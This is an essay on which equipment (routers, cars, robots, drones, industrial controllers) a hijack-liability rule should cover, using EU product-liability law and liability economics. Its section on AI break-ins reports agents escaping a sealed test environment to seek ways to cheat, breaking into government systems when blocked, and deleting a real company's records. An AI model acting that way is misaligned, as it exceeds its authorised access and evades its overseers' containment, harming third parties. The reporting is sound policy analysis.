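# Which machines a hijack-liability rule should cover: routers, vehicles, robots, drones and industrial controllers

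## The proposal and the equipment in question

A hijack-liability rule makes an owner, operator or manufacturer compensate the people whom a hijacked machine has harmed. A person or an AI system hijacks a machine by gaining control of its functions without the right to do so. In principle the intruder should pay, but intruders are often anonymous, abroad or penniless, and nobody can sue an AI system because it is not a legal person. The loss then stays with the victim, unless the victim has an ordinary claim against a firm that built or ran the machine badly.

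Hijackers could remotely take over home routers, cars, robots, drones and the controllers that open valves in a waterworks. These machines have little in common apart from a network connection, so a legislator who favors a hijack-liability rule has to decide which of them it should cover.

### What Buterin proposed

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version of the rule for AI hijackers in *d/acc* (January 2025). The title stands for a programme of favouring technologies that help defence more than attack, without giving central authorities more power. In the liability passage, he answers a critic who thinks dangerous AI may be only a few years away and asks what regulation Buterin would support in that case.

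Buterin begins with the usual candidates for liability, who are the users of an AI system, the deployers who offer it as a service, and the developers who build it. He likes user liability best, because the user decides what the system does. The classic objection is that a user may be anonymous or have little money, so no one could pay for a catastrophe. Buterin thinks people overstate this objection but accepts it as valid, so he turns to deployers and developers, and then to "other actors in the pipeline" who are more certain to have resources. He calls liability for these other actors "under-explored". His example is liability for "owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over (eg. by hacking)" while the AI carries out "some catastrophically harmful action". This would give very many people a reason to secure the world's infrastructure, "especially computing and bio".

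Buterin's proposal is only two sentences long. He does not name classes of machine, mention manufacturers as defendants, or say how much harm makes an action catastrophic and whether an owner with excellent security would still have to pay. He sets no limit on who can be a defendant, but the rule applies only when the hijacker is an AI and the action is catastrophic, so it would not cover a criminal gang that stops a factory for ransom.

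Buterin wanted liability to reach beyond users because they may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, but that reason does not justify covering "any equipment". A cloud company or a hospital chain probably has the resources, but a household with a router is no better able to pay than a penniless user. Still, he has a reason to dislike lists. He complained that SB-1047, a 2024 California bill on the most powerful AI models, fitted the technology of its day too closely because it relied on training-cost thresholds that cheaper models soon undercut. A statute that lists routers, cars and drones could become outdated in the same way. Drafting by class gives up some of the generality Buterin wanted, which is worth doing only if the classes really differ.

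He makes only modest claims for liability. He concedes that it does not cover militaries, and says that if he came to think something stronger was necessary, he would turn to a standing capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

### Where the harm happens

An intruder who hijacks a router can use it to relay traffic, hide the source of an attack, or help flood a website with requests. The household may notice nothing. The harm happens elsewhere, perhaps at a hospital whose systems stop responding, and thousands of other routers may have played the same part. A hijacked valve, car or robot does the harm itself, to people who are near it or depend on it. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* gives a hypothetical case in which an intruder in an engineer's workstation changes a controller's setting while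 the operator's display still shows a normal process. Something is then wrong with the tap water, although every customer database is intact.

The difference matters to a court because a person harmed by the valve can identify one machine and one owner. An attack through ten thousand routers involves ten thousand households, and it would have gone ahead even if any one of them had unplugged its router. Making each household pay for the whole loss seems absurd, but a ten-thousandth share would hardly cover the cost of collecting it.

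Buterin's phrase "computing and bio" would include data centres. A hijacked data centre resembles the router in that its harm happens elsewhere, but it contributes far more to an attack and its owner usually has money. The location of the harm is therefore not enough to decide which machines the rule should cover.

The main classes, with the people usually behind them, are these:

| Class | Usual owner | Who else may control it | What a hijacker may gain |
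|---|---|---|---|
| Routers, cameras and appliances (consumer IoT) | Households | The maker; for many routers, the internet provider | A relay for traffic; sound and pictures; sometimes heat or motors |
| Cars | Households, leasing firms, fleets | The maker; a driverless-taxi service | Depending on the model, locks, braking or steering |
| Home and humanoid robots | Households, businesses | The maker; remote human helpers | Movement close to people; cameras indoors |
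| Drones | Hobbyists, survey and delivery firms, public bodies | The firm that runs the flights | A flying object that can fall or strike |
| Industrial controllers | Utilities, factories, pipeline companies | Maintenance contractors | Valves, motors, circuit breakers |
| Medical devices | Hospitals; patients, for some devices | The maker; the clinic | Doses, readings, alarms |
| Manufacturer servers | The maker | The maker's cloud supplier | Commands to every machine of a model |

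Consumer IoT (internet of things) means household devices with an internet connection. Operational technology (OT) means the computers that measure and control physical processes in plants, grids and pipelines. OT relies mainly on industrial controllers, which are rugged computers that open valves, start motors or trip breakers according to a stored program. Engineers usually call these programmable logic controllers (PLCs).

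The owner is the person or organization the machine belongs to. The operator is whoever runs the machine or controls the service that commands it. Often they are the same, but a city may own a waterworks and pay a contractor to run it, and an investor may own a fleet of taxis that another company's software dispatches. The manufacturer designs and sells the machine. For many connected products, it also runs a backend after the sale, meaning servers that authenticate users and send commands and updates to every machine of a model. A household with a cleaning robot owns it and starts it, but has no control over its software or the server that sends it commands.

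Buterin does not say whether that manufacturer is an "operator". It is one under the definition just given, as long as the backend can command the machine. Elsewhere in the passage he defends the general principle of "putting a 'tax' on control", which supports this reading. A narrower reading would leave the household as the only defendant in the cases where it could have done least to prevent the hijack.

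### Fault, strict liability and penalties

Buterin left open the form of liability, which could be negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the defendant's machine caused the harm, and the defendant pays however careful it was.

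An invented example shows how strict liability and negligence affect an owner's incentives. Suppose a utility has a remotely controlled valve with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hijacked each year, and a hijack would do £20 million of harm to the neighbours. The expected loss is £20,000 a year. A better gateway would cost £6,000 a year and halve the chance of a hijack, cutting the expected loss by £10,000 a year. Under strict liability, the utility buys the gateway because it costs less than the losses it prevents. Under negligence, it probably buys it too, because a court that weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm avoided would consider the utility careless for not having it.

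The two rules differ on who bears the remaining £10,000 a year of risk. Under negligence, the neighbours bear it, because a careful utility owes nothing. Strict liability shifts it to the utility, which then has a reason to ask whether the valve needs a remote connection at all. The court also doesn't have to decide what security was reasonable on the day of the attack, which is hard to judge when attackers' tools change every few months. The drawback of strict liability is that some owners will pay for intrusions they could not have prevented.

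Both calculations assume that the defendant can pay. If the harm is £1 billion and the utility is worth £50 million, the utility can lose at most £50 million, so it will take only as much care as it would to avoid a £50 million harm. This problem arises in nearly every case under a rule that applies only to catastrophes.

Compensation also differs from a penalty. It goes to the victim and is based on the victim's loss, whereas a penalty goes to the state and usually has statutory limits. A regulator can often impose a penalty for weak security before anyone is hurt. If a utility is fined £1 million for leaving a controller exposed, a family whose house was flooded when the controller was hijacked gets none of that money. Both compensation and penalties give the utility a reason to secure the controller, so a country with heavy penalties may need a hijack-liability rule more to compensate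 victims than to deter weak security.

### What AI systems have broken into so far

When Buterin wrote, an AI taking over equipment by itself was mostly hypothetical. The evidence changed during 2026, partly because of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must work its way through. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in spring 2026, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which The Decoder describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, before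 the controls. A few weeks later, a newer version of the same model finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Those networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access. AISI then built a harder network, "Zero Energy", which imitates a research company with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and automated protection on its machines. Nobody planted a route for attackers to follow. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run. The newer one needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

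The result has large caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided.

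Haigh also expects openly downloadable models of comparable skill during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months. This may be the most important forecast for Buterin's proposal, because someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers needs no deployer and may be impossible to find. The owner of the hijacked equipment could then be the only defendant left with money. For attacks on industrial targets, the gap between open and leading models may be wider than Haigh supposes. The security firm Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems, and Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* gives success rates of about 90 per cent for three leading commercial models and 36.2 per cent for the best open one. Frenos sells security to such plants, and it tested whether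 models could plan attacks from supplied information, not whether they could carry them out.

The other evidence comes from real networks, where AI agents (models with tools and a goal, working through many steps alone) broke into systems without authorisation. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* reports that they had escaped a sealed test environment and were looking for information that would let them cheat. Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. In one, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a model that was supposed to attack a fictional company reached a real one with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. Meta also disclosed a breach.

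AISI reported that in its own tests it ran seven models 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that the institute knew of no real-world harm.

Most of these agents had been told to hack something as part of a test, but the agent that entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June had not. OpenAI had set it to research public health spending, and when it met a block it broke in, then reached three other government systems, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Anadolu that AI companies gain from hype about what their systems can do. Their accounts therefore deserve some skepticism. This applies less to AISI, which has no model to sell,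 or to the Australian government, which complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell it about the break-in.

All of these intrusions reached computer systems rather than machines that move. In November, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, still described such events as occurring "so far" in cyberspace. The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November involved email-copying scripts that the agent never ran. No case publicly disclosed up to early December 2026 involves an AI agent taking over a car, robot, drone or valve on its own initiative.

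The consultancy Booz Allen built a copy of a factory network in its Virginia laboratory, with real controllers and a robotic arm, and gave AI models eight attack goals. The models met all eight, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In the last test, a model found the arm, took administrative control and moved it. In another run, a model went from the network's edge to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Humans approved every physical action. The models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, weaknesses that an owner or a manufacturer could have removed. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that Booz Allen chose the goals and the environment itself, that it did not name the models, and that nobody has yet replicated the work.

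Human attackers have begun to use AI against industrial equipment. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that American agencies issued a warning about Siemens controllers in August. In an earlier Mexican case, AI helped an intruder identify a water utility's management interface, though the evidence suggests the intruder did not reach the controls. How much AI contributes to physical damage is much less clear. In October, an attack that investigators attribute to Iran's Revolutionary Guards hit more than 700 businesses in France, stopping cooling systems, spoiling food and starting fires. Researchers found possible links between the attackers' tools and servers running Anthropic's Claude, but ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* cautions that nobody has shown that the model took part in the attacks themselves. The French case would probably meet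 neither condition of the trigger in Buterin's wording, since people seem to have directed the attack and the harm, though serious, was hardly a catastrophe. It also involved commercial refrigeration, which few people would list among dangerous machines. That equipment would fall within a class defined by what a controller does, but not within one defined by type of site, such as power stations and water works.

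## A test for including a class of equipment

A legislator needs a reason to cover one machine and not another, whether the statute lists sites, products or functions. Most reasons come from five questions: how much harm a hijack can do, who could have prevented it, who can pay, whether the victim can prove it, and what existing law leaves uncovered. The legislator should ask these questions separately for each possible defendant, because a class may be a much better candidate if the manufacturer pays than if the owner does.

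### Harm from one machine and from many

The case for covering a class of equipment is strong if one hijacked machine could kill or injure someone or destroy a lot of property. A car whose brakes can be accessed remotely meets this test, but a single router does not, because an attack that uses many routers would be almost as strong without any one of them. A class can also qualify if an intruder could take over many of its machines at once.

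Average harm is a poor guide here, as an invented example shows. Suppose there are 100,000 robots of one model, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being hijacked in a year, and each hijack does €2 million of harm. If intruders attack the robots one at a time, about ten hijacks happen a year and the harm is €20 million. Now suppose that all the robots share one weakness, with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that someone exploits it on every robot. The average is still €20 million a year, but almost every year has no harm and a rare year has €200 billion, which no manufacturer or insurer could pay. The second case is surely exaggerated, since an intruder could hardly arrange a €2 million accident in every home, but a legislator who looked only at the average would not see any difference between the two cases.

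### Who could have prevented the hijack

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives a standard economic model of precautions. Let x be the amount a party spends on security each year, p(x) the probability of a harmful hijack at that level of spending, and H the harm. More spending lowers p, though each extra euro usually achieves less than the one before. The total cost to society is

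x + p(x)H

and it is lowest when one more euro of security reduces the expected harm by exactly one euro, which is the condition −p′(x)H = 1. For a single precaution with a fixed price, the rule is simply to buy it if it costs less than the fall in probability multiplied by the harm.

A party that has to pay for all the harm faces the same calculation as society, so it spends the right amount. This works only if its spending changes p. A household cannot rewrite its robot's software or guard the manufacturer's server, so its spending doesn't change p for an attack on either. Making the household liable moves the loss from one unlucky person to another and might persuade a few households not to own a robot, but it won't make any robot safer.

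A good answer to the question of prevention therefore names both a party and a precaution. In Booz Allen's factory tests, for example, the AI models relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. A plant's owner can change a password, but only the manufacturer can redesign the protocol. If the owner alone were liable, passwords would improve quickly, but protocols would improve only if owners began to refuse equipment with weak ones or isolated it from the rest of the network.

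### Who can pay

Shavell's paper is mainly about the judgment-proof problem, which arises when parties cannot pay for all the harm they cause, like the utility worth £50 million that faced £1 billion of harm in the earlier example. In the model, a party whose assets A are smaller than the harm H can lose only A, so a precaution is worth to that party only the fall in the probability of harm multiplied by A.

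The two cases below are invented. Both assume strict liability, no insurance, and a party that cares only about its average costs.

| | Robot owner | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a hijack (H) | €2 million | €50 million |
| Assets (A) | €100,000 | More than €50 million |
| Yearly cost of the precaution | €20 | €150,000 |
| Yearly risk without it | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Yearly risk with it | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% |
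| Yearly value to society | €100 | €250,000 |
| Yearly value to the party | €5 | €250,000 |
| Does the party buy it? | No | Yes |

The robot owner's precaution costs €20 and is worth €100 to society, but it would save the owner only €5. Strict liability would make it worth buying only for an owner with assets of more than €400,000. The utility buys its precaution because it has as much at stake as its neighbours. It would not do so if its assets were below €30 million, so the claim that utilities can pay should be checked for small waterworks.

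Negligence gives poor defendants more reason to take precautions than strict liability does. A careful party owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability the precaution only makes an accident less likely. For a robot owner with €300,000, the €20 precaution saves an average of €15 a year under strict liability and €30 under negligence, so the owner buys it only under negligence. The original owner, with €100,000, would save only €10 under negligence and still refuse. Shavell proves the general result, but he assumes that courts set the standard of care at the right level, which seems optimistic for the security of a household robot.

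The judgment-proof problem also affects whether people own the machine at all. Without the precaution, the robot does an average of €200 of harm a year, of which the owner with €100,000 expects to pay €10. A fair premium for full insurance would be €200, and €190 of it would cover losses the owner would not otherwise pay, so few such owners would insure unless the law required it. Compulsory insurance leads to proper care only if insurers can see what precautions people take. The law could instead require owners to have a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that this may keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities.

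Making someone other than the injurer liable is the remedy closest to Buterin's proposal. Shavell expects this to reduce risk to the degree that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. Buterin wanted equipment owners to stand in for attackers who cannot pay, but a household may have too few assets and too little control. The robot's manufacturer may have enough of both. If it could halve the risk for €20 a robot, and had enough money to pay for the harm, the precaution would be worth €100 to it, so it would take the precaution and probably add the €20 to the price. The test should therefore require one party that can both prevent hijackings and pay for the harm, or at least two parties, one able to do each, with a contract between them.

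### Proof of the hijack

A defendant may also escape liability because nobody can connect it to the harm. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating this problem from inability to pay, which economists have often treated as the same thing. If victims can prove only 40 per cent of hijacks, the utility in the table expects to pay for 40 per cent of the harm. Its precaution is then worth €100,000 a year to it but costs €150,000, so it skips the precaution even if it could pay for all the harm. Better records would fix this, and in theory so would larger awards, but larger awards have no effect on a household that has already lost everything.

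The victim may have to prove that the machine did the harm and that an intruder was controlling it at the time. If the rule is limited to AI hijackers, as Buterin's wording suggests, the victim may also have to prove that the intruder was an AI system. The October attack on French businesses suggests that this could be close to impossible.

Sometimes the defendant is the one who wants to prove a hijack. An owner who would ordinarily be liable for a machine's accidents may claim that a hacker caused one, and a victim without access to the machine's records cannot easily rebut the claim. A class of equipment does well on proof if the machine or its manufacturer's backend keeps records that an intruder cannot easily erase, and if whoever holds those records must hand them over. A class with poor records need not be excluded permanently, because the law can require better ones.

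### What existing law leaves uncovered

A new rule adds little where victims already have a good claim. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) describes three routes to compensation in the EU. Victims can sue anyone whose fault caused the harm, including the attacker. They can claim under national laws that impose strict liability for certain dangerous things, commonly motor vehicles, aircraft and nuclear plants. They can also claim against the manufacturer of a defective product for injury and for damage to consumer property. Someone hurt in a traffic accident may have all three claims, against the driver, the vehicle's owner and its manufacturer. But if a hijacked valve causes the injury, the victim may have only the claims based on fault or a defect, and both can fail if the attacker has vanished, the owner was reasonably careful and the controller was as secure as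 others of its time.

US courts had barely begun to deal with hijacked products by 2021. Lawsuits had pushed carmakers towards safer designs from the late 1960s, and in 2015 some legal commentators expected a similar wave of lawsuits against makers of connected devices. *Will Products Liability Litigation Help Protect IoT Users from Cyber-Physical Attacks?* (Fichtner and Strader, 2022) reports a search of federal decisions, state appeal decisions and law reviews up to 2021. The search found two relevant cases, both brought by car owners and both dismissed before trial.

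In *Cahen v. Toyota*, nobody claimed that any of the cars had been hacked, and the court considered the risk speculative. *Flynn v. FCA* followed a magazine's demonstration in which security researchers took over a Jeep. The court at first let most of the case continue, but in 2020 it dismissed the claims because the owners had shown no actual or imminent injury. The demonstration was the only known hack among 1.2 million vehicles.

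Fichtner and Strader concluded that product liability was unlikely to improve the physical security of connected devices soon. They expected an injured claimant to face four obstacles:

- There must be a real hack with a real injury.
- The claimant must show that weak security is a defect, usually by pointing to a reasonable alternative design. Every connected product could be made somewhat safer, so this takes more than the fact of a hack.
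- The manufacturer can argue that the criminal caused the harm, and courts often excuse a manufacturer for a crime that it could not readily foresee.
- A user who ignored a warning or failed to install an update may have accepted the risk.

Negligence looked no easier to them, since the industry had no agreed standard of security against which a court could measure a manufacturer.

The paper's evidence does not fully support its conclusion. Neither claimant group had suffered a physical injury, so the cases are weak evidence of how a court would treat someone who had. The search would also have missed private settlements and most state trial rulings, and the paper has no measure of what manufacturers spend on security. Still, a manufacturer reading the law reports in 2021 would have found no example of a company paying compensation over a hijacked device.

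Later European law solves part of this problem. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, explains that the new Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so claimants no longer have to argue about whether faulty code counts. The car owners in *Cahen* and *Flynn* would probably still have got nothing under it, because it compensates for damage and they faced only a risk. It also doesn't cover the utility that bought a sound controller and then exposed it to the internet, or help American claimants in American courts.

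### The European Parliament's attempt at a list

Legislators came closest to a class list in the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution adopted on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It asked the Commission to propose a new regulation and supplied a text. The text made operators strictly liable for "high-risk" AI systems, which an annex would list exhaustively. Operators could not escape liability by showing that they had been careful. They could escape it only by showing force majeure, meaning an overwhelming outside event, and the text did not specify whether a skilled hack would count.

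An earlier European Parliament draft (2020), by the German member Axel Voss, listed five classes in its annex: drones, vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5 (which can drive themselves without a human ready to take over), autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots, and autonomous machines for cleaning public places. CMS's *Regulating high-risk AI* confirms that the final version dropped the list. Parliament voted by a huge majority for a text that provides for a list, but left the annex blank.

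The draft had covered only the "deployer" who decides to use a system. The European Parliament widened this to two kinds of operator. A frontend operator has some control over the risk and benefits from using the system. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support, which fairly describes a manufacturer backend. The two would be jointly liable and then divide the compensation according to how much control each had, although a backend operator that counted as a producer under product liability law would be liable under that law instead. Both would have to carry insurance. Total compensation for each incident would be capped at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage. A hundred people injured by one machine would therefore share at most €2 million, an average of €20,000 each, which makes the scheme a poor fit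 for Buterin's catastrophes.

Parliament considered ordinary fault-based law sufficient for most hacking cases, because hacking is itself a wrongful act, but saw a need for more where the hacker is "untraceable or impecunious". For AI systems outside the list, the text therefore made the operator liable whenever such a hacker had interfered with the system. This is nearly a hijack-liability rule, and it predates Buterin's by a little over four years.

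The Commission never proposed the regulation. Its 2022 impact assessment considered strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, possibly with compulsory insurance, but the AI Liability Directive it proposed that September was a milder measure to help claimants with procedure and proof. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced the directive's likely withdrawal in February 2025, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October.

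The idea survived the directive's withdrawal. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, again recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, this time with a single responsible operator. In September 2026, Voss and three other members called for an AI Liability Act, according to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*. The Commission defended the withdrawal the following month, Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Parliament itself is split, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

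### Lists that are too wide or too narrow

One of Voss's five classes, "autonomous robots", would have been too wide because it could include a household's care robot. A household that decides when the robot runs has some control over it and benefits from it, so the household would probably be a frontend operator. It would then owe up to €2 million after a hijack, even if it had installed every update. The clause on untraceable hackers was wider still, since it applied to any unlisted AI device. It apparently overrode the defence of having taken care, and it left the amount owed to national law, so the owner of a harmless-looking device could have owed more than the operator of a listed drone.

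The same list was too narrow for hijacking because the European Parliament draft dealt with machines that make their own decisions. An industrial controller that follows a stored program makes no such decisions, so it would have been outside the list, and probably outside the regulation, even though a hijacker could use it to poison a town's water. The Jeep in the magazine demonstration would also have been left out because it had a human driver. A machine's autonomy in normal use is a poor guide to what it can do under someone else's command, which is what matters in a hijack.

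Lists also go out of date. The European Parliament wanted the Commission to review the annex at least every six months, with any change taking effect six months after adoption. A class of machine that became dangerous just after a review could therefore stay off the list for a year, whereas AISI's simulated industrial network went from unbeaten to beaten within weeks. Parliament added an exception to address this problem. An unlisted system that had caused repeated serious incidents would be subject to strict liability, and if it was later listed, that liability would apply from the first incident. This helps victims, but only after several people have been hurt, and operators cannot buy insurance in advance for liability imposed retroactively.

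A definition by function would go out of date more slowly. It might cover any equipment that a remote command can cause to move, heat up or release something. But that would include every connected kettle and garage door, so the legislator would still have to narrow it by asking who could have prevented the hijack and who can pay.

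## What manufacturers already owe for software and cybersecurity defects

In the EU, manufacturers are already strictly liable for some hijacks under product liability law, which requires the victim to show that the machine was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that first reach the EU market after 9 December 2026.

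### A claim from start to finish

Suppose a household buys a newly marketed robot lawnmower in March 2027. In November, a security researcher tells the manufacturer about a flaw that lets a stranger take control of the mower over the internet. The manufacturer could send a fix to every mower but never does. The following June, an intruder who is never found drives the mower off the lawn and into a neighbour. Her medical bills and lost wages come to €40,000, and she also loses a €300 bicycle.

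The neighbour can claim even though she bought nothing from the manufacturer, because the right belongs to any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, she can claim from the fulfilment company that stored and shipped the mower. If she cannot identify any liable firm in the EU, she can ask the shop to name one or to name its own supplier. The shop becomes liable if it does neither within a month.

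The mower's software counts as a product whether it runs on the mower or in the cloud. The Directive also covers a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. A manufacturer's server that starts and steers the mower would be a related service, and so would count as a component of the mower. Internet access would not be a related service, so the neighbour has no claim against the household's internet provider under these rules.

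She then has to show that the mower was defective. Under Article 7, a court considers all the circumstances, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements" and when the mower left the manufacturer's control. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, confirm that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective. The hijack alone does not prove a defect, since a skilled intruder might defeat even very good security. But the neighbour has a strong case if the manufacturer knew for seven months that strangers could steer a machine with blades. Her case would be weaker if she could only point to a safer new model, because under Article 7 the existence of a better version or an update does not by itself make a product defective.

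Most of the evidence she needs belongs to the manufacturer. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. This could include the researcher's warning and the server's record of commands. The order has to be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the mower was defective. Article 10 provides the same presumption in two other situations, and a third that can also cover causation:

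- The mower breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Such rules may come from the Machinery Regulation or the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

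The malfunction presumption may not help much after a hijack, because a mower that carries out an intruder's commands as it would its owner's has arguably worked as designed. The complexity presumption looks more useful, because the neighbour would otherwise have to explain how somebody broke into a system she has never seen. Once she has established a defect, and if the harm is of a kind that defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

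### The manufacturer's defences

Article 11 lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. The manufacturer loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a related service or a lack of necessary safety updates, as long as these are within its control. Under the Directive, being able to supply updates counts as control.

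The neighbour probably doesn't need this exception, because her mower had the flaw from the start. The exception would matter if a mower's encryption was sound in 2027 but a new technique broke it in 2030. The Directive does not require manufacturers to supply updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied the missing update may have to pay for the injury.

The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect while the mower was under the manufacturer's control. The test depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the firm's own engineers knew. This defence fails here because a researcher had already reported the flaw. Meeting a security standard is no defence either. Compliance with the law excuses a manufacturer only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

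Manufacturers may still argue that the intruder, not they, caused the injury. Fichtner and Strader expected this argument to be a serious obstacle for American claimants. Article 13 removes it in the EU by providing that a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product. The recitals give the exploitation of a cybersecurity vulnerability as an example.

The neighbour should therefore recover the full €40,000 and the value of her bicycle, which the old directive would have excluded because it fell below the €500 threshold for property damage. Unlike the European Parliament's 2020 text, the Directive does not cap compensation, and neither a contract nor national law can add a cap.

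She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable firm. Her right also ends ten years after the mower reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge, unless she has already sued. Routine updates do not restart the ten-year period, so a manufacturer could still be sending commands to a machine after its liability under the Directive has ended. This is a particular weakness for industrial equipment, which plants often keep for more than ten years.

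A successful claim is also worth little if the manufacturer cannot pay, which is most likely when an intruder exploits the same flaw in thousands of machines. The European Union's Directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. Member states can choose to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms, preferably without public money.

### If the owner refused the update

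Now suppose the manufacturer released the correction in December and the mower's owner never installed it. If the mower injured the owner, a court could reduce or refuse compensation because of the owner's negligence. The neighbour has done nothing wrong, and the owner is a third party to her claim, so under Article 13 she could probably still recover full compensation.

The recitals, however, exclude liability for a missing update if the manufacturer supplied one and the owner did not install it. The answer probably depends on when the flaw arose. If it arose after the sale, the manufacturer regains its "defect arose later" defence. If the mower had the flaw when it was sold, that defence was never available, and the neighbour still seems to have a claim. The manufacturer would argue that a mower with a free fix available is as safe as anyone can expect, and courts have not yet decided the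 point.

The owner is not liable under the Directive in either case, because it covers manufacturers and other firms in the supply chain, not people who merely own or operate a machine. This is the largest difference from Buterin's proposal, which was aimed at owners and operators. The neighbour could sue the owner under national negligence law, but her compensation would depend on the household's savings or insurance.

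### An older machine

The 1985 directive continues to apply to a mower that reached the market in 2025. The neighbour could still win, because the mower is a physical product and had the flaw from the start. But she would have to prove the defect without the new disclosure rules and presumptions. If the flaw had arisen after the sale, the manufacturer could rely on that as a defence even though it could send updates.

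The law firm Jones Day warns that modifications and updates may bring older products under the new rules. The recitals limit this to updates that substantially modify the product. Where product-safety law sets no other threshold, an update counts only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the hazard. An ordinary security patch would rarely do this. A claimant might argue that an update is software first marketed in 2027, and so a new product. That argument could help if the update introduced the flaw, but not if the manufacturer failed to send an update.

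Most machines that an intruder could hijack in 2027 will have reached the market before the cut-off date. The old rules could matter well into the 2030s for equipment with a long working life.

### A damaged factory

The Directive is least useful to businesses. Suppose an intruder exploits a defect in a new industrial controller and starts a fire in a factory. The victims' claims against the controller's manufacturer would be as follows:

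| Loss | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A worker's burns | Yes |
| Damage to a neighbour's house | Yes |
| A self-employed courier's van, also used for family trips | Yes |
| The factory company's €3 million press | No; the company is not a natural person and uses the press only for business |
| The company's production data | No; the data are for professional use |
| A customer's loss from late deliveries | No; this is pure economic loss |

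The company may still have a claim for negligence or under its contract with the supplier, although such contracts often limit the supplier's liability. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that software services sold only between businesses are largely outside the Directive. The Directive probably would not have covered most of the losses in October's attack on French businesses either, such as spoiled food, even if the refrigeration equipment had been new and defective.

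For industrial controllers, legislators should consider injuries separately from business losses. Injured workers and neighbours already have a strict-liability claim against the manufacturer if the controller was defective, but not if it was sound and the factory left it exposed to attack.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

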